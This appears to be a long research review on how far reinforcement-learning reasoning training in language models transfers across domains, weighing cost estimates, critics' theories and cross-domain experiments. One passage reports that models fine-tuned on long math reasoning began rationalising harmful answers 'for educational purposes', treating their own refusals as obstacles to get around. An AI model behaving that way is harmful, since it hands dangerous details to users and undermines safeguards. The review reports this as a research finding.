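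Computer use is also an imperfect test of the theory, because Patel mentions other reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and how quickly video fills the context window. The argument about courts and elections does not depend on computer use, but it is much stronger for final outcomes than for the work that leads to them. A developer can have a model draft the same legal brief a thousand times and pay lawyers to write the grading criteria. Dubois sees nothing special about mathematics or code that would keep developers from optimising other domains in the same way. Whether a model that had practiced every part of a lawyer's job could then win cases would still depend on transfer.

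### Theories that take centuries to check

A month earlier, Patel had made a related argument that experiments have taken decades or centuries to verify the biggest scientific theories. This was a reply to people who expect AI to be unusually good at scientific breakthroughs because experiments can verify theories. Ancient critics rejected Aristarchus's sun-centred theory because it implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and nobody measured this shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. When Copernicus proposed a sun-centred system in 1543, it was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one and no simpler, so a model trained with a verifier that rewarded accurate predictions would have learned to prefer Ptolemy's.

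Grading the reasoning instead of the result would not have solved the problem. Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there must be another planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. Astronomers also attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained the irregularity in 1915. The reasoning was much the same in both cases, so a grader at the time would have had little basis for rewarding one and penalising the other.

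This argument applies to choices between large theories, which are a small part of scientific work. A chemist who wants to know whether a reaction produces a certain substance can often find out within days. The argument also doesn't rule out transfer. Einstein had never practiced on a series of scientific revolutions with feedback after each, so his judgement must have come from elsewhere, and a model's might too. But people who expect only partial transfer have less reason to expect this, because they think a model has to learn judgement domain by domain. They should expect AI to remain weak at choosing between theories even after it becomes excellent at working out what each theory implies.

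### What each new ability would cost

Toner was unsure how narrow each training domain would have to be. If models generalise well, one modest dataset might be enough for a role as broad as personal assistant or online business manager. Otherwise, a model would need separate training to book a flight, schedule a meeting and brief its user on the day ahead.

Patel describes an even finer division in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist mentioned having to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed what makes human workers valuable. A new colleague can learn such tasks from a few words of explanation, whereas a model would have to be trained on the way one particular laboratory prepares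 its slides, then trained again for the next small task.

Market prices allow a rough estimate of how much the division matters. According to Epoch AI's interviewees, one training task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put simpler website replicas at about $20,000 each and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.)

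Developers also have to pay for computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. At those rates, a task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a developer uses it in five runs. They attribute the 64 attempts to R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, which would reduce the total to $600. They use the $2,400 figure to argue that developers should pay thousands of dollars for a good task, and their company sells such tasks.

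Suppose that a broad field requires 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, plus $2,400 of computing per task. One field then costs $3.4 million, and a thousand cost $3.4 billion. A large developer could afford that, since Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. If each field instead splits into 100 skills that each need as much training as the whole field did, the total rises to $340 billion, or $34 billion if each skill needs only a tenth as many tasks. All these inputs are guesses, but under them Toner's two versions differ in cost by a factor of 10 to 100, even though both count as partial transfer.

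Expertise may be harder to get than money. Dubois says that OpenAI has an algorithm it can apply in many places, and that the main constraints are collecting the right data and finding people who know and care about a given problem. The people who build models use them for coding every day and notice what is wrong, but Dubois would not know what to change in a model's legal work. Paying for data also does not guarantee an improvement. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on AI data companies, reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430) for a record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a work task. It also says that model developers have started to calculate the return on these purchases and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess.

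When only one laboratory needs the training, a developer cannot spread the cost over millions of users, so the customer might have to pay for it. In CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026), Mercor's co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, predicts that every job will need its own AI agents and every company will need a way to train them on its own work. Foody has a commercial interest in this prediction, because Mercor supplies the experts for this kind of training.

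### Whether any result could refute it

This wide range makes the middle position hard to refute. Under Barber's option B, a model shows "some" generalisation and "perhaps" needs retraining. That description fits both a model that masters legal work after 300 examples and one that needs a new dataset for every type of contract, a difference that matters to anyone planning a business around AI.

Researchers could test the claim by measuring how much the earlier reasoning training reduces the domain training a model needs. They would take a base model and a copy trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then train both on increasing numbers of legal tasks, with the same inference compute for each answer. Suppose the base model needs 5,000 tasks to match a competent junior lawyer. If the reasoning model also needs 5,000, its earlier training didn't help, which would support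 minimal generalisation. If it needs none, transfer is broad. If it needs 500, transfer is partial, and the tenfold reduction measures its size. Toner's forecast is the easiest to test because she gave a number. It would be wrong if broad fields routinely took tens of thousands of examples.

The middle position also implies that models should do worse in domains where nobody can train them than in similar domains where developers can. Patel imagines training a model endlessly in replayable environments, then sending it to Texas in 1948, where it gives Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning a Senate seat than Johnson could have come up with himself. If a model could do the equivalent today, and its developer showed that it had no training on politics, Narasimhan and Newman would be wrong.

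### If verifiers become cheap

Branwen argued that if developers can set up verifiers cheaply, they can quickly "o3-ize" every important domain, especially with help from models that are already expert programmers and mathematicians. Hundreds of separate rounds of training would then, in practice, give much the same result as broad transfer.

There are signs of this in office software. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that training environments lose value as models improve, because a developer can eventually have a model such as GPT-6 Astra build an environment for making slides instead of buying one. Coding skill would then help with slides even if coding practice taught the model nothing about design, because the model could build the environment it needs to practice making them.

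But a verifier that is easy to run satisfies only one of Karpathy's three conditions. It can score a legal strategy or a plan for a new business, but it cannot restart the trial or the market so that the model can try again. Whether transfer is partial or broad would still matter a great deal in those domains and in the many tasks too small to justify a training run.

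## The case for minimal generalisation

Nobody in Barber's survey chose the third option, minimal generalisation, outright, but critics have since made a serious case for it. Their case combines three claims. The first is that heavy training in a few domains may turn a model into a specialist. The second is that models may not improve in areas where developers had no reward to give them. The third is that current learning methods may lack whatever lets people apply what they know to new situations.

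Someone can hold any of these views and still expect a lot from AI. Finbarr Timbers had seen no evidence of general transfer but thought it plausible. He also told Barber that models could surpass the best human experts on tasks with verifiable rewards, because nothing in the training method limits them to that level.

### Training that narrows a model

Gwern Branwen complained to Barber that everyone neglects to ask what developers are scaling. He expects ever heavier training on a few domains to reduce transfer, but this forecast does not cover a model trained across hundreds of domains.

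Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence (SSI), described a related problem in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. More pretraining improved models more or less uniformly at everything, because developers trained on all the text they could get. For reinforcement learning, they have to choose tasks, and Sutskever suspects that they inadvertently choose ones resembling the benchmarks they want to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will rise much faster than their usefulness. He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when it fixes the second.

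Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so. But he also said that the second student has an "it factor", so the two differed before either began to practise. The first student would probably not have had a better career by stopping after 100 hours. So the analogy supports the claim that models lack something people have, but it is weak evidence that practice makes a learner narrower.

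To test Branwen's forecast, a developer would have to keep training a model on the same few domains and measure its performance elsewhere. Leading developers have not publicly run that experiment, and they have been adding domains. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data and environments. Rane saw "some amount" of generalisation but also "fundamental limitations", and said that models from different companies were diverging as some companies concentrated on coding and others on business or consumer uses. Either specialisation or partial transfer would produce this pattern.

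OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gave mixed evidence. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), it scored about 80 Elo points below its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, which means losing about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. It also did worse on banking support and long documents. But it hallucinated less and did far better in games it had never seen, which would be unexpected if it had only become narrower. The two models may differ in much besides reinforcement learning, so neither the losses nor the gains properly test Branwen's forecast.

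### Domains without rewards

Aidan McLaughlin made the case bluntly in *The Problem with Reasoners* (2024), an essay from about two months after OpenAI announced o1. He concluded that models like o1 "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training" because most domains lack clear and frequent rewards. He gave the example of training an agent to write philosophy essays. A teacher's grades could serve as the reward, but then the agent would never surpass the teacher.

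McLaughlin cited OpenAI's own results, in which o1-preview, an early release of o1, did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing, despite costing six times as much. He also pointed to the smaller o1-mini, which only matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on a test of emotional understanding. When he asked an early version of DeepSeek's R1 and an ordinary language model to reason their way to a haiku, he could not tell which was the reasoning model. R1 did not reason in the style it used on mathematics.

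One haiku shows very little, and McLaughlin's experience did not fit the thesis well. He found o1-preview "great" at tasks unlike those in its training, and explained this by the model's size, which he was guessing at. His conclusion therefore depends on attributing the model's successes outside mathematics to pretraining and its failures to reinforcement learning.

The first of the essay's two predictions was that longer chains of thought would weaken other abilities. The longest chains McLaughlin had seen from o1 were about 10,000 tokens, and he warned that training o3 to think for a million tokens might produce a model that only did mathematics. So far, developers have not had to make that trade-off. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on a single visual puzzle, and the models that followed have not been confined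 to mathematics.

McLaughlin's second prediction was that if companies built better reasoners but not larger models, AI would stay at GPT-4's level in corporate strategy, philosophy, understanding social trends and giving feedback on essays. This is harder to score, because it applies only if models didn't get larger, and he did not specify how to measure GPT-4's level. Law is a similar field, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey, who said Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". But the quotation comes from OpenAI's launch announcement and doesn't show how much legal work Astra was trained on.

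Whenever a model improves in a domain that seems to lack rewards, a sceptic can reply that the developer found a way to supply them. Outsiders usually can't check whether this happened, as with OpenAI's Deep Research.

### What people may have that models lack

Sutskever's main claim in the interview was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He accepts that evolution gave people an advantage in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. At five, he could recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his life in his parents' house. But people haven't been doing mathematics or writing code for long enough for evolution to have prepared them for it. Since they still learn these skills quickly and reliably, Sutskever infers that people have a better method of learning, and not just better built-in knowledge.

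The inference is reasonable, but mathematics may draw on older abilities. Chollet and colleagues list elementary arithmetic and basic topology among the concepts that children everywhere acquire by about age four. Early familiarity with objects and numbers could make a new subject such as algebra much easier to learn, even if evolution never selected for it.

Sutskever suggested that part of the answer is a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a teenager learning to drive can sense mistakes without a teacher. The reinforcement learning used for models like R1 gives no signal until the final answer. But Sutskever also said that anything a model can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. A value function would therefore speed up training without necessarily making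 its results more general. He said he had ideas about a deeper principle but could not discuss them, so nobody outside SSI can assess them.

### Poor transfer and slow learning

A model can seem to generalise badly because training in one domain doesn't help it in another, or because the training helps but the model has poor sample efficiency, meaning it still needs far more examples than a person would.

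Driving illustrates both poor sample efficiency and poor transfer. The reporter who wrote Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had more than 100,000 times as much practice on real roads. This ratio overstates the difference in sample efficiency, because the total includes miles driven after the system was competent. The system also can't write the reporter's article, which is a failure of transfer.

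Improving transfer does not necessarily improve learning efficiency, or vice versa. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that training on mathematics and code reduces the number of legal tasks a model needs from 5,000 to 500. If a trainee lawyer needs 50, the model still needs ten times as many as the trainee, even though its earlier training transferred well. Another learner might be as efficient as the trainee, needing only 50 tasks in every field, but get no benefit from the fields it had already studied.

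Only the absence of transfer supports Barber's option C. Slow learning is compatible with option B. Developers can compensate for it by spending more, except in domains such as elections and court cases, where they cannot get enough tasks.

In the interview, Patel also distinguished sample efficiency from ease of teaching. A model might need few examples and still require an engineer to turn every lesson into a graded task, whereas junior researchers pick up a mentor's approach without graded tasks.

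### Chollet's prediction and its failure

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, has long defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder. On this definition, a model that is superhuman in a thousand domains it was trained on could still have little intelligence.

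In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI could reliably automate a domain if the pretraining data covered it well enough and the task gave verifiable feedback. They said human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way. They granted that reasoning models could adapt to tasks somewhat removed from their existing knowledge, provided that knowledge covered the broader domain. This is closer to partial transfer than to none, but it implies that models should perform poorly on truly unfamiliar tasks.

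On this basis, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, predicted that AI would need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game in ARC-AGI-3, where players must discover the rules for themselves. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with access to OpenAI's own system for managing its memory, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

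Before the result, Chollet said in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that any rapid rise in scores, then below 1%, would be real progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pixel Magazine reports that after the result he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and moved his forecast for AGI to an earlier date. ARC Prize called the result progress toward generalisation, but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

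The result refutes the claim that models always need more experience of a new environment than people do. It does not show how much training a model needs before it can learn that quickly. Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read, and outsiders do not know whether its training also included similar games. Sutskever could therefore still be right that people learn from much less data over a lifetime than models do.

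### Retrieval, symbols and reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that reasoning models reason in the usual sense. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he proposes that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data. A chain of thought would then work like mumbling to jog one's memory, and its words would matter less than whether they bring up something useful. When his laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall.

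This finding makes the reflection and backtracking in a model's output weaker evidence of general reasoning skills, since that text may not be what produces the answer. But it does not show that transfer is poor, because mumbling could help in any domain. Kambhampati's more relevant prediction is that models fail when a problem needs more steps than their training prepared them for. Apple researchers reported such a failure in 2025. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that a training quirk in older models had caused it, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem.

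Kambhampati accepts that the limit has moved. But if every success just moves it again, no result could refute his theory, so he would need to say in advance where newer models will fail. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in one attempt. Kambhampati called these "wondrous times" but still holds that models stitch together steps they have absorbed. If stitching can produce a proof no one had found before, it includes much of what mathematicians mean by reasoning. The proof is little evidence that reasoning transfers to other domains, though, because developers train models heavily on mathematics.

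Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but not reliably beyond it, and he repeats the argument in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (Communications of the ACM). *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) gives this view some support. It found that reasoning models' accuracy still fluctuates strongly when simple problems are varied without changing their structure or difficulty.

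Marcus has also campaigned for systems that represent the world in explicit symbols. While playing the ARC games, Astra kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own, which Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called "extraordinarily" vindicating. The shorthand suggests that symbols are useful, but if ordinary training led Astra to invent it, developers may not need to build symbols in, which weakens the case for a different architecture. Marcus said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected Astra to do best in verifiable domains. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in a bet he made at the end of 2024.

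*General Reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests the architectural claim more directly by having language models do scientific research in invented toy domains. The models could do it, though not reliably, and the post concludes that no fundamental limit of the architecture would keep them from reaching AGI.

### The critics' alternatives

Several critics are now building rivals to the systems they criticise. Chollet's company, Ndea, aims to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs, according to the interview programme Lightcone. Sutskever, whose company SSI has raised $3 billion, imagines its product as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or doctor on the job.

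Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to pursue world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions. According to Transformer, his preferred design compresses visual and audio input into an abstract summary instead of predicting each word or pixel. A robot using Meta's version of this design moved objects on command without having seen those particular objects before. The robot generalised to new objects within a familiar kind of task, as reasoning models do when they solve new mathematics problems.

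These founders have a financial interest in the belief that scaling will fall short, just as Mechanize has one in the belief that more environments will help. If one of the founders succeeded, that would show that another method works, but reasoning models might still generalise well enough to make that method unnecessary.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects the outside world to limit the pace of AI progress, said in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that he would watch for significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks, which would count against his view. Astra's scores alone do not show this, because the ARC games are closed tasks. A developer could test this more directly by training a model only on games and measuring whether it became better at running a business.

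## Experiments that train in one domain and test in others

Several research groups have run smaller versions of this kind of test by training a known model in one domain and measuring how its scores change in others. The models are small, mostly between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the training runs are short.

In most of the experiments, training on mathematics, code or science improves performance on the others. The benefit is much smaller for law, medicine and logic puzzles. However, some of the largest gains and losses probably come more from how a model formats its answers than from how well it reasons.

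### Training only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began by comparing more than 20 published reasoning models with their starting models. They sorted benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (coding, science, planning and healthcare exams) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions about format. For each benchmark, they divided the change in score by the original score to get a relative gain. They then defined a "transferability index":

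TI = 100 × (mean relative gain in the other group) / (mean relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means that relative gains were half as large as in mathematics. A negative index means that the model got worse.

On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine listed SFT models had a negative index, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. But seven of the SFT models started from models that could already follow instructions, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models. A model that already follows instructions well has more room to get worse on these tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

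To compare training methods, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another to imitate solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, including its long chains of thought, after discarding solutions with wrong answers. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
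|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 10.9 points and the science score by 15.1 points, which is good evidence against the view that gains barely transfer to other domains. The score on healthcare exams rose by only 2.6 points, which fits partial transfer better than a skill that works everywhere.

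The transferability index makes the transfer look larger than it was. The reinforcement learning copy has an index of about 80 for other reasoning, but most of that comes from the planning benchmark. The base model scored 10.7% on that benchmark's multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing, so it probably wasn't answering in a form the scoring program could read. Both training methods raised the score above 65%. Without that benchmark, the published scores give an index of about 15 for reinforcement learning and about 0 for SFT.

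### Learning from the model's own outputs

The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference between the two methods to on-policy training rather than to the reward. In on-policy training, a model learns from outputs it produces during training. GRPO is on-policy because it scores the model's own attempts, while imitating a teacher is off-policy because another model wrote the text. In the newer experiments, on-policy training transferred better even when the training signal was supervised.

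One likely reason is that a model changes less when it learns from its own outputs. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the base model π₀ and the trained model π assign the same probability to every output *y*, and grows as they move apart:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(*y*) × ln[π₀(*y*)/π(*y*)]

Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem with method A in 18% of attempts, solves it with method B in 2%, and fails in 80%. Reinforcement learning that makes both methods more common by the same factor might change these figures to 81%, 9% and 10%. Imitating a teacher that nearly always uses method B might change them to 1%, 89% and 10%. Both trained models succeed in 90% of attempts, but the divergence is about 1.36 for the first and 2.11 for the second, because the second rarely uses method A, which produced most of the base model's successes.

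Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left scores on the unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged. SFT achieved similar improvements only with a loss of older abilities, which was greatest when the new task was mathematics. The divergence explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a much smaller network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd.

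Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the reward. They worked out which set of correct labels would move the network least from its starting point, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, a model trained to imitate the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model kept as much of its old ability as that model did, even though the imitation training was off-policy. Staying close to the model's original behavior therefore seems to be what protects old abilities, and training a model on its own outputs is a convenient way to keep it close.

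*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model made little difference in most cases, so the penalty does not seem to be the main reason. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused considerable forgetting, but having the updated model write new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data) reduced it substantially.

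Chen and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT is surprising in theory. SFT pushes a model to cover everything in the target data, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on outputs that already do well, which might seem more likely to wipe out old abilities. They simulated both objectives with simple bell curves. When a single curve had to cover both old and new tasks, SFT caused slightly less forgetting. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the new-task curve and left the old one nearly untouched, while SFT took probability away from the old one. They think the second case is closer to a real language model, which is plausible but hard to check.

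The style of the training examples may also contribute to forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) mathematically analyzes a simple classifier in which even correct examples can cause forgetting. A model that imitates the examples also learns their style, and fitting that style can change its answers to older questions. Reinforcement learning avoids this in the analysis because it rewards every correct answer equally, whatever its style.

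These experiments on forgetting explain how a model keeps old abilities, but transfer also requires improvement. They help explain why the copy that Huan and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning did not get worse at following instructions, but not why it got better at programming. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Online SFT for LLM Reasoning*, improved a model by training it on its own outputs, without any reward. The gains on hard mathematics problems were comparable to those from GRPO, but they were in the domain the model was trained on.

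### Giving imitation more time

Huan and colleagues ran SFT for only 1.5 epochs, which Ren, Wang and colleagues suspected was too short. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), they trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions from the same teacher. Transfer was again weak after one epoch, but after eight, scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval. Several scores fell at first and then recovered, so stopping early would have made SFT appear to harm other domains.

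Repeating problems helped more than seeing new ones. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Training on code alone also improved mathematics, raising the score on the 2024 AIME from the base model's 14.7% to 60.3%, compared with 66.0% after training on mathematics.

Better formatting does not seem to explain most of this transfer. Ren and colleagues trained another copy on the same mathematics problems and final solutions, with the exploratory reasoning before each solution removed. This copy could still learn how to present an answer, but it reached only 40.3% on LiveCodeBench and 48.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The full chains of thought therefore produced most of the gain, though some of it may come from the extra inference compute that long chains use. The teacher was also a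 general-purpose reasoning model, so its solutions may have passed on habits it learned outside mathematics.

The new results also cast doubt on the worst losses in the earlier experiment. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a statement contains invented information, so random guessing should get about half the questions right. A score of 2.3% after SFT is too low to be explained by lost knowledge. Ren and colleagues' model scored 72.8% on the same benchmark after eight epochs, and 75.2% in a one-epoch run. Before fine-tuning, the base model scored 54.7% in their tests but 35.7% in Huan and colleagues', so the two groups' evaluation methods must have differed considerably. The 2.3% score probably means that the scoring program could not find an answer in the model's output.

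Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, three of them outside mathematics. This means it is too simple to say that reinforcement learning generalises and imitation doesn't. It does not show that SFT is the better method, because the researchers did not match total computation and GRPO's results depend heavily on its settings.

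Model size made a large difference. Trained on identical data, a 14-billion-parameter model improved across domains, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model copied the length of the teacher's reasoning but gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. Experiments on very small models may therefore underestimate how well training transfers across domains in larger ones.

After training on mathematics with long chains of thought, the models also complied with harmful requests more often. They would begin with a warning, justify answering "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. Such rationalising appeared in 67.3% of responses, up from 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated their own refusals as another obstacle. If so, a general but unwanted habit carried over from mathematics.

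### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

Law and medicine often require weighing conflicting evidence or working with incomplete information, which mathematics problems seldom do. *Breaking Barriers* tested transfer to such work by comparing 18 published models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. The paper groups law, finance, medicine and fact-checking as "knowledge-intensive reasoning". On average, reinforcement learning raised Pass@1 by 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in other domains.

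A few extreme results strongly affect the second average. Three models lost more than 20 points each outside their training domains, and without them the average is a gain of 1.3 points. But one model gained 24 points, and without all four the average is −0.3. The median is −2.5, and 12 of the 18 models got worse. This looks more like no transfer or a small loss than a large loss, and it is clearly not broad improvement. Eight of the models also got worse in their own training domains, so they had no in-domain gain to carry over.

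One of the three models with large drops was Fino1-8B, which its developers had trained on finance. Its score on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, fell from 3.26% to 1.28%. PubMedQA answers are yes, no or maybe, so guessing would get about a third right. Both scores are so far below that level that they probably measure whether the model produced a readable answer, so we can learn very little from them about how finance training affects medical reasoning.

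Models trained only on mathematics improved by 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code. Models trained only on code improved by 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. Oddly, both groups improved more in the domain they weren't trained on. The two domains may share skills, or training may have fixed a general problem in how the models answered that had happened to lower scores more in the other domain. Models trained on either or both domains did not improve on knowledge-intensive tasks, where the average change was −0.3 points.

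These published models differ in their algorithms, data and starting points, so the researchers also ran their own experiment. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs and used GRPO to train three copies, each on 40,000 examples from a single domain (mathematics, coding or knowledge-intensive questions). None improved significantly on the other two domains taken together. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics. It also got better at code but worse at knowledge-intensive tasks, for a combined loss of 1.8 points across those two domains.

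The third copy improved at mathematics but got significantly worse on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks. The researchers interpret this as a sign that knowledge-intensive tasks have little in common, so practice on one subject does not help with the next. This is plausible, since knowing how to read a balance sheet is not much use in diagnosing a patient. But the training failed in its own domain, so the result is a poor test of how knowledge-intensive skills transfer.

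The results also depend on the starting model. A model that has imitated R1 has already learned to write long chains of thought, so any benefit of that habit in law or medicine is already in its starting score, and the experiment could detect only what further training added. When the researchers repeated the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.4 points in the other domains. The researchers stress that the gap between mathematics and the other domains was about five points for both starting models. However, the model that had imitated R1 got worse outside mathematics, which is forgetting, while Llama got better, which is transfer.

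The gap also widened during training and levelled off after about one epoch. This fits Gwern Branwen's forecast of specialisation, but it also fits almost any theory in which practice helps most with the task practised. Stronger support for the forecast would be evidence that performance in other domains stops improving or falls while training continues. A run of one or two epochs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model is too small to show whether this happens in leading models.

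*Breaking Barriers* and Ren and colleagues seem to disagree about whether larger models transfer better. In *Breaking Barriers*, the larger versions of the published models had a bigger advantage in the domains they were trained on over other domains, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Ren and colleagues found that larger models transferred better. Their comparison is cleaner because they trained four sizes of one model family on identical data, but they used SFT, so the results might differ with reinforcement learning.

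### Domains that need their own training

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six domains using a training set they call Guru. Models got better at mathematics, code and science when trained in other domains, but they didn't improve much at logic, simulation or questions about tables unless they were trained in that domain. The researchers think this is because models see far more mathematics, code and science in pretraining than the other three.

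Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar division with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained four copies with GRPO, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, science, logic or a mixed set of 36 types of puzzle. The logic problems were all "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie.

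Training in any of the four domains improved mathematics by between 18 and 26 points. Training on 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from training on 5,000 mathematics problems. Since puzzles about liars are unlikely to teach nearly as much mathematics as mathematics problems do, the model had probably learned the mathematics in pretraining, and either kind of training got it to use what it knew. Yang and colleagues give much the same explanation.

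Transfer from mathematics to logic was weak. Training on logic problems raised the logic score from 21.1% to 97.7%, but mathematics training raised it only from 21.3% to 30.3%. Scores on the mixed puzzles rose by 26.7 points with training on those puzzles and by less than 4 points with any other training. Knights and knaves puzzles require almost no outside knowledge, so they should have been among the first tasks to benefit if mathematics training strengthened a general ability to reason from stated facts. The results therefore favour the view that transfer is partial and each domain needs its own training, at least for a model this small.

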